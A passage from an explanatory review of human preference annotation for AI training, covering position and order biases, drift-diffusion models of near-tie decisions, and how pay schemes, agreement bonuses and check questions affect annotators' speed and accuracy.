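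How often annotators switch between the options may be a more useful measure than how long they take. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they compared AI-generated images, a task with no text to read. People switched between the images more often per second when they were less confident. The loops in PreferRead suggest that something similar happens with text, but people could also loop back because they have forgotten a detail of the first response.

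Researchers could test whether near-ties slow annotators down by changing the utility difference while keeping the reading almost the same. For example, they could replace one correct number in a response with a slightly wrong number for some annotators and an absurd one for others. The two versions would have the same length and nearly the same wording, so a difference in time would be much easier to attribute to the choice rather than to the reading. Researchers could also show some pairs again a few days later to see whether the slower answers were the ones people reversed.

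## Position and order effects when options are nearly equal

When an annotator can't decide between two responses, small things such as which one is on the left may settle the choice. **Position bias** is a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears. It has three forms:

- **Left against right.** Someone favors one side of the screen or table.
- **First against second.** Someone favors the option they see, hear or taste earlier, or the later one.
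- **Carry-over.** The previous pair affects the next choice, as when someone who has just picked left tends to pick left again.

Position and order effects are easy to confuse, because people who read from left to right usually read the left option first. Harrison, Binetti and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Order Errors in Duration Judgment Are Independent of Spatial Positioning*, separated them by showing two patterns one after the other, either in the same place or in different places. The order of the patterns affected people's errors in judging which lasted longer, but their location did not.

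### Adding a bias to the choice formula

Suppose a person leans toward the left, and A is on the left. We can add the strength of this lean, *b*, to the logistic formula:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

If A is on the right, *b* becomes −*b*. The table shows what happens when *b* is 0.4.

| *d* | A on the left | A on the right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
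| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Being on the left has the same effect on choice as an extra 0.4 of scaled utility. The person will therefore usually pick the worse option if it is on the left and the difference is below 0.4. The same bias hardly affects choices when the difference is much larger.

Some position biases still have a large effect when one option is clearly better. Suppose someone clicks left without looking on 20% of trials and otherwise chooses without bias. At a tie, they also pick A 60% of the time if it is on the left and 40% if it is on the right, but at *d* = 3 the rates are still 96% and 76%. Easy pairs can therefore help distinguish this carelessness from a slight lean. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) model each crowd worker as having some probability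 of comparing the options properly and otherwise responding to irrelevant features such as position.

### Two kinds of bias in the drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person may favor the left because the evidence starts closer to that boundary, as in the earlier example, or because it drifts toward the left throughout the decision. If the options are tied and the boundary is 1, moving the starting point by 0.2 and shifting the drift rate by 0.2 both make the person choose left 60% of the time. The difference appears when we sort the answers by decision time:

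| Decision time | Chose left, shifted start | Chose left, shifted drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 77% | 60% |
| 0.5 s | 60% | 60% |
| 1 s | 52% | 60% |
| 1.5 s | 50% | 60% |

A starting point shifted toward the left affects quick decisions most, because noise has had little time to outweigh it. A drift rate shifted toward the left keeps adding evidence for that side, so it affects slow decisions too. The shifted starting point also makes left choices faster on average than right choices, but with the shifted drift rate both average 0.99 seconds. Equal response times for the two sides therefore don't rule out a bias.

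*Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to study how one choice affects the next in six sets of perceptual data, such as judgments of moving dots and faint sounds. Of 193 people, 95 mainly repeated their previous choice and 30 mainly switched. Whether the other 68 tended to repeat or switch depended partly on whether their previous choice had been correct. These tendencies persisted in slow answers, and the shift in drift rate predicted who would repeat and who would switch. The starting point also moved slightly, but usually toward switching, even in people who tended to repeat.

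This is good evidence that carry-over in perception works mainly through the drift rate. It is less clear that a preference for the left side works this way. The test is also harder to apply to choices between snacks, because the decision boundary may fall over time. That would make the effect of a shifted drift rate fade in slow answers, so it would look more like the effect of a shifted starting point.

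Averages can also hide carry-over. If half the people in a group tend to repeat and half tend to switch, the group average will show no effect. Wilcox found no average carry-over in his lottery experiment, but some individuals may still have had it.

### Time-order errors

According to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, Fechner noticed in 1860 that people's judgments of two weights depended on which one they lifted first. Psychologists call this a **time-order error** and have since found it in judgments of loudness, brightness and taste, among other things.

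Schumacher and Voss (2023), in *Duration discrimination*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 21 people heard two bursts of noise, one second apart, and said which was longer. One burst always lasted 500 milliseconds, and the other lasted between 400 and 600. People told them apart better when the 500-millisecond burst came first. In Schumacher and Voss's fitted drift-diffusion model, the length of the second burst affected the drift rate about twice as much as the length of the first. The first burst had a very small effect on the starting point.

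One explanation for order effects is that people's memory of the first stimulus moves toward the average of what they have experienced so far. *Prior and Present Evidence* applies this idea to vibrations that averaged 34 hertz. If someone feels 30 hertz and then 26, the memory of the first vibration moves up toward 34, away from the second, so the pair becomes easier to tell apart. If 26 comes first, its memory moves up toward 30 and the pair becomes harder to tell apart.

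A single number *b* can't describe this, because the same order helps with some pairs and hurts with others. In *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence that order changes how well people tell two stimuli apart, as well as which one they favor. They point out that simple models based on the difference between two impressions can't easily explain it. The effect is probably weaker when both options stay in view, such as two responses on a screen, because people can look back instead of relying on memory.

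### Tastings, products and votes

Order effects also occur when there is no right answer, but they are less regular. Bugakova and colleagues cite work from 1969 that found position bias in paired product tests. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) used records of 136 tastings, each with seven whiskies. People rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favorite more often than the others. This held after the researchers adjusted for the whiskies' age and alcohol content. But the order wasn't random. Stronger whiskies tended to come later, and the organizers may have saved the best until last in ways that age and alcohol content don't capture. Drinking the first six whiskies may also have made people rate the seventh more generously.

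Other tasting results are mixed:

- In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, average liking for an almond drink ranged from 5.8 to 7.3 depending on when people tasted it, and was highest when it came last. This happened in only one of the test settings. Order made no significant difference when people tasted the drink at home.
- In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, the position of a grape juice affected ratings of its taste but not of its color or of how much people liked it overall. Carry-over from the previous juice wasn't significant.
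- In *First Is Best*, people associated the first of two options more strongly with "better" on an automatic measure, but they didn't report liking it more.

These studies mostly don't compare near-ties with clear cases. Two others come closer because they looked at options with equal scores. The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange used to list answers with the same score from oldest to newest, but switched to random order in August 2009. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when they were first on the list than when the order was random. The advantage of being first grew with the number of answers, perhaps because fewer people read to the end of a long list.

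By contrast, *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) found no such effect when students compared projects that they had given the same grade. They preferred projects they had seen earlier or later about as often as random ordering would produce. The results may differ because the students had already looked at every project to grade it.

### Position in preference annotation

The average position bias in human preference annotation seems to be small. The clearest estimate comes from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The researchers randomly assigned the responses to the left and right. Excluding ties, people chose the left one 50.8% of the time when the advertisement had a label and 50.9% when it didn't. For overall preference, the estimates of *b* were 0.07 and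 0.06. If two responses had equal value, a bias of 0.07 would make people choose the left one 52% of the time.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when placement was random. *Cheems* (2025) found no significant position preference among human annotators, and de Langis and colleagues found none in PreferRead.

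Language models used as judges are a poor guide to how people behave when options are nearly equal. One model in the *Automated Concept Discovery* study chose the second response more than 60% of the time. In Ai and colleagues' benchmark, the most extreme estimate of *b* for overall preference was −0.92, for a model that favored the version on the right.

Two datasets show a slight preference among people for the second response. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares role-playing responses, option B won 43.6% of the votes and option A 39.2%. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%:

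| Preference | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% |

Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, as we should expect if position mainly affects near-ties. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators had also rated the second response as more helpful 39.3% of the time, against 33.9% for the first. Because the responses weren't placed at random, we can't tell whether the second responses were better or position affected the ratings too.

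An even split can also be misleading. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models. Model A won 49.94% of the time, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. However, the researchers describe the split as consistent with the dataset's balanced construction. If its compilers balanced the labels A and B, the split is weak evidence of which side of the screen people favored.

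A small average bias can also hide a few people with a very strong one. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) identified only six of 346 crowd workers as biased when they judged which of two texts was harder to read, and two of those six favored the right. In a task with images, though, one worker chose left 96 times and another chose left 90 times, and neither ever chose right. These two were probably clicking without looking rather than breaking ties.

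### What random order fixes

If developers place responses at random, each appears in the favored position about half the time. With *b* = 0.4 and *d* = 1, a person picks the better response 80% of the time when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without bias. Across many comparisons, the bias then favors neither response, but a single label still partly reflects where the responses were.

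The extra noise is small in this example because the bias is small. For the person who clicks left without looking on 20% of trials, random placement gives an error rate of 14% at *d* = 3, compared with 5% for someone who always looks. A very strong bias can make a clear preference look like a near-tie. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, the average is only 55%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same pull toward 50% for automated judges when each pair appears in both orders.

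Position also affects repeat consistency. At an exact tie with *b* = 0.4, a person chooses the same option twice 52% of the time if the options stay in place, but 48% if they switch sides. With a stronger bias that makes the person choose left 75% of the time, the rates are 63% and 38%. Repeat consistency below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preference changed. Researchers measuring noise alone should account for whether the options switched sides.

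### Measuring the bias with both orders

Researchers can measure order bias directly by showing each pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with people, using 15 pairs of responses for each of 25 instructions, then the same pairs with the two responses in reverse order.

Someone who picks left both times has chosen a different response each time. But this alone isn't evidence of bias, because a person without any bias will pick the same side twice on half of all exact ties. What matters is whether they pick left twice more often than right twice. If the two answers are independent, the logistic formula gives

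$$b = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{pairs with left chosen twice}}{\text{pairs with right chosen twice}}$$

If a person judges 100 pairs in both orders and picks left twice on 36 of them and right twice on 16, the estimated bias toward the left is ½ ln(36/16) ≈ 0.4. The utility difference between options A and B cancels out because it shifts the log-odds of choosing A by the same amount in both orders, while the bias raises them in one order and lowers them in the other. Researchers can therefore combine near-ties and clear cases, although the clear cases add little because people rarely pick the same side twice on them.

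The estimate is too uncertain to be useful if someone sees only a few pairs, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which leaves fewer pairs to count. Showing every pair twice also doubles the work. An alternative that needs only one label per pair is to place the responses at random, record which side each one was on, and estimate *b* along with the utilities, as Ai and colleagues did. However, a single *b* for everyone would miss annotators who favor opposite sides.

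## Time pressure, piece-rate pay and the speed-accuracy tradeoff

In the drift-diffusion model, people in a hurry have a lower boundary. This makes them faster and less accurate on every pair, by amounts that vary from pair to pair. The table compares a careful person (boundary 1) with a hasty one (boundary 0.5), using the model's formulas for accuracy and mean decision time in seconds.

| Drift rate | Accuracy, careful | Accuracy, hasty | Decision time, careful | Decision time, hasty |
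|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Haste lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points at a drift rate of 1, which is close to the largest loss at any drift rate, but by only about 5 points at 0.2 or 3. On a near-tie, even the careful person does little better than chance, so there isn't much accuracy to lose. When one option is far better, a little evidence is usually enough to identify it.

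Response time also depends less on the utility difference when people hurry. The careful person takes 0.66 seconds longer at a drift rate of 0.2 than at 3, while the hasty person takes only 0.10 seconds longer. If annotators rush, it will therefore be harder to tell from their response times which pairs were close in utility.

### Hurried choices between foods

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, tested this with eight hungry students at Caltech. The students rated 50 foods from −2 to 2 and then made 750 choices in each of two sessions. In one session they answered only once they were sure, and in the other as fast as they could. In each trial, two foods appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students chose by looking left or right.

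| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated food | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 574 ms | 426 ms |
| Mean time, ratings 1 point apart | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean time, ratings 4 points apart | 517 ms | 401 ms |

Response time clearly depended less on the size of the difference when the students hurried. It fell by 32 milliseconds across the range of differences, compared with 99 milliseconds when they took their time. The loss of accuracy is less certain (p = 0.09), because two of the eight students were more accurate when they hurried.

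The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each session and found that the boundary was lower under time pressure for all eight students, by about 40% on average. The drift rate also seemed to vary more from trial to trial, although this could be chance. If the difference is real, hurried people both stop earlier and get worse evidence while they deliberate.

Time limits can also change which option people favor, which a lower boundary alone can't do. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* compared people who had to choose quickly between a gamble and a sure amount with people who had to wait before answering. Time pressure changed how often people gambled in three of the four samples. Some people also miss the deadline. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* analyzed those people separately and found that ignoring them would have led to very different conclusions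 about how people perform under pressure. If the slowest people drop out of the data, those who remain may be the ones who found the choices easy.

### Whether near-ties deserve the extra time

Near-ties take the longest to decide, but a mistake on one costs the least. Suppose the drift rate equals the utility difference. Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 then has these effects on an average choice:

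| Utility difference | Time saved | Utility lost | Utility lost per second saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 s | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.53 s | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.18 s | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Someone with many choices to make and limited time should therefore spend less of it on near-ties, but people don't seem to do this. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, report that people consistently spend too much time on choices between options they value almost equally, and that a simple intervention left them better off. An experiment published in 2016 found that people kept spending too long on choices with little at stake, even when the incentives favored choices where one option was worth much more than the other. They divided their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long.

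Long response times on near-ties don't by themselves show that people are making a mistake, since nobody knows in advance which pairs those are. In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) defend the extra time, arguing that further thought can make a noisy estimate of value more precise. The gains from the intervention are better evidence of a mistake, because people with a good rule for when to stop shouldn't benefit from being interrupted.

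Errors caused by haste may be reasonable too. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that people made more errors in risky choices when their time was more costly, and argue that this is rational. An annotator's time also has a cost, which depends on how the developer pays.

### What a worker paid per label should do

Suppose an annotator reads each pair for 30 seconds and then decides, with a drift rate of 1 per 30 seconds. The numbers in this example come from the drift-diffusion model.

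| | Careful (boundary 1) | Hasty (boundary 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 53 s | 37 s |
| Labels per hour | 68 | 97 |
| Correct labels per hour | 60 | 71 |
| Wrong labels per hour | 8 | 26 |
| Correct minus wrong, per hour | 52 | 45 |
| Correct minus wrong, per 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The hasty annotator produces 43% more labels per hour, including more correct ones. But the number of wrong labels more than triples, so the surplus of correct over wrong labels falls. If wrong labels cancel out correct ones in training, the developer pays more per hour of annotation and gets less useful training signal.

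Collecting more labels per pair is an inefficient way to offset hasty errors. A majority vote of five hasty annotators is right 88% of the time if their errors are independent. A single careful annotator is equally accurate in less than a third of their combined time, since each of the five has to read the pair separately.

The boundary that earns the most money depends on what the developer pays for:

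| Payment | Best-paid boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per label | 0 (guess after reading) | 50% |
| Per correct label | About 0.4 | 69% |
| Per correct label, with an equal fine for each wrong one | About 0.9 | 86% |
| Per hour | Any | Depends on the annotator |

An annotator paid per label earns even more per hour by not reading at all. Paying only for correct labels still favors haste, because an annotator who gets a label wrong loses only the time spent on it. It also requires the developer to know which labels are correct. Hourly pay removes the financial reason to rush, but it gives the annotator no financial reason to be careful, or to work at all.

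A flat price per label also penalizes careful work on near-ties. At 50 cents a pair, the careful annotator earns about $45 an hour on pairs with a drift rate of 3 but only $30 on pairs with a drift rate of 0.2. The hasty annotator earns $52 on the first kind of pair and $48 on the second. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, also says that flat rates leave slower or more careful annotators with very low hourly wages. It recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, extra pay for complex items and no excessive time limits.

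Telling annotators how long a task should take might also make them rush. In a laboratory experiment by Bhui, information about completion times affected how long people were willing to keep going. Once they had passed the point when they expected to finish, they sped up, even though this lowered the quality of their work and cost them money.

### What pay does in experiments

Other kinds of online work provide more experimental evidence on pay than preference annotation does. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, had workers search graphs of a star's brightness for dips caused by a planet passing in front of it. They paid some workers per graph, some per dip marked and some for their time. The three methods cost about the same, but the quality of the work and the time spent on it differed significantly.

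The researchers also had to stop workers from exploiting each payment method. They required at least five seconds per graph so that people paid per graph couldn't click straight through. They allowed at most eight marks per graph, since people paid per mark could otherwise mark dips that weren't there. They ended the session after three minutes of inactivity so that people paid for their time couldn't sit idle. Workers cared about more than money, and a significant percentage said they had stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work.

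Piece rates can work well if something else protects quality. Mao and colleagues cite a 2000 study by the economist Edward Lazear, in which productivity at a car windshield replacement company rose by 44% after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield. The company also had a policy that discouraged poor work. Careless preference labels are much harder to notice than leaking windshields.

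Paying more per task doesn't reliably improve quality. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that crowd workers completed more tasks for higher pay but didn't do them any better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the higher pay didn't lead them to take more care. Workers produced better results for less money when they had to finish a whole batch to be paid.

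Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 people to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone had accepted the task for 50 cents, and the researchers then randomly varied the terms:

- Workers who could earn an extra dollar for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus.
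- Workers who got the extra dollar whatever they did also caught 1.3 more.
- Among workers with no bonus, those who knew that a single mistake was enough to get paid caught 1.5 fewer.

The guarantee probably lowered quality because workers on such platforms normally worry that the requester will refuse to pay for poor work. If so, ordinary pay per task already rewards quality to some extent, and higher pay gives workers more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what workers had to do. The effects of the two bonuses were barely statistically significant, so their size is uncertain.

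The researchers also compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. Bonuses are therefore unlikely to help much with near-ties, where longer deliberation barely improves accuracy. They should help most with pairs of medium difficulty, though the proofreading study didn't test this. Duffy and Smith's line experiment is compatible with this prediction, since doubling the pay didn't make people better at picking the longer line.

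### Bonuses for agreement

If there is no answer key, a developer can pay annotators for agreeing with one another. This has worked for questions with right answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives and found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating what others would answer. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The two best schemes each added almost half a correct answer, and one of them penalized workers for disagreeing with others.

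When two options are nearly tied, earning a bonus for agreement depends mostly on luck. The table shows an annotator's chance of earning a bonus for matching a careful colleague with the same preferences, and how much longer it takes to answer carefully, assuming the drift rate is again per 30 seconds.

| Drift rate | Hasty annotator | Careful annotator | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 52% | 22 s |
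| 1 | 68% | 79% | 16 s |
| 3 | 95% | above 99% | 5 s |

Thinking for 22 more seconds about a near-tie raises an annotator's chance of an agreement bonus by one percentage point. The annotator would earn far more by guessing what other people will pick. If all the annotators choose the longer response whenever they are unsure, they will agree on every near-tie, and the reward model will learn a preference for length that none of them has. The bonus also penalizes annotators who honestly report an unusual but stable preference.

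One alternative is to base pay on "golden questions", which are checks with known answers hidden among the ordinary pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies this approach for preference data and reports that noise in such data often exceeds 20%. That figure alone doesn't show that annotators are careless, because in the model even a careful person picks the worse option 20% of the time when the drift rate is 0.7.

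Golden questions need clear answers, so they catch guessing more easily than haste. On 20 golden questions with a drift rate of 3, someone who clicks at random averages ten mistakes and a hasty reader averages one. Annotators who recognize the golden questions can also take care on those and rush the rest.

### How many checks a developer needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modeled how hard it is to detect careless preference annotation. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the others. If an expert labels the same pairs, the chance that they agree on a pair is

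$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

where *p* is a careful annotator's chance of preferring the first response and *p*ₑ is the expert's. If both are 0.6, *c* is only 0.04, so a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%. A developer would need nearly 4,000 such pairs to tell them apart with reasonable confidence (a 5% chance of passing the coin-tosser and a 20% chance of failing the careful annotator). If both probabilities are 0.88, about 16 pairs are enough.

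Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated the preference probabilities in four such datasets and calculated the minimum number of checks per annotator that any method based on one label per pair would need. The minimum was between 100 and 500 for the three datasets with many close pairs, and far lower for the fourth, where most preferences were clear. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking several hundred of them each week is hardly practical.

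One proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they give the same answer. In the model behind this proposal, careful annotators contradict themselves at a fixed, fairly low rate, so repeated pairs are more informative than an expert's opinion when many pairs split the population evenly.

This method works well if the split comes from lasting differences in taste, but it loses its advantage if the pairs are near-ties for each annotator. Someone who picks the first response 60% of the time gives the same answer twice on only 52% of pairs, the same rate at which they would agree with an expert with the same 60% preference. The repeat test with ten ChatGPT users suggests that the actual situation is between these two cases. If careful annotators repeat 68% of their choices, as those users did, a developer would need about 45 repeated pairs to tell one from someone choosing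 at random. Annotators can also cheat the test easily, since always choosing the longer response gives perfect consistency.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of basing pay on these checks: a fixed bonus for annotators who pass a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. A threshold gives annotators a strong reason to improve only if they are close to it. Someone comfortably above it gains almost nothing from more care. With steadily rising pay, each additional check passed earns the annotator the same amount.

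The researchers measure how far each scheme falls short of what the developer could achieve by observing quality directly. With *n* checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/*n* for steadily rising pay and to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a bonus. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by 75% under steadily rising pay and about 56% under a bonus.

These predictions come from a model that holds the number of labels fixed, so annotators can choose how much care to take but can't earn more by labeling more pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show which scheme would work better for annotators who are also paid per label, since each scheme would then have to outweigh the extra money they could earn by rushing.
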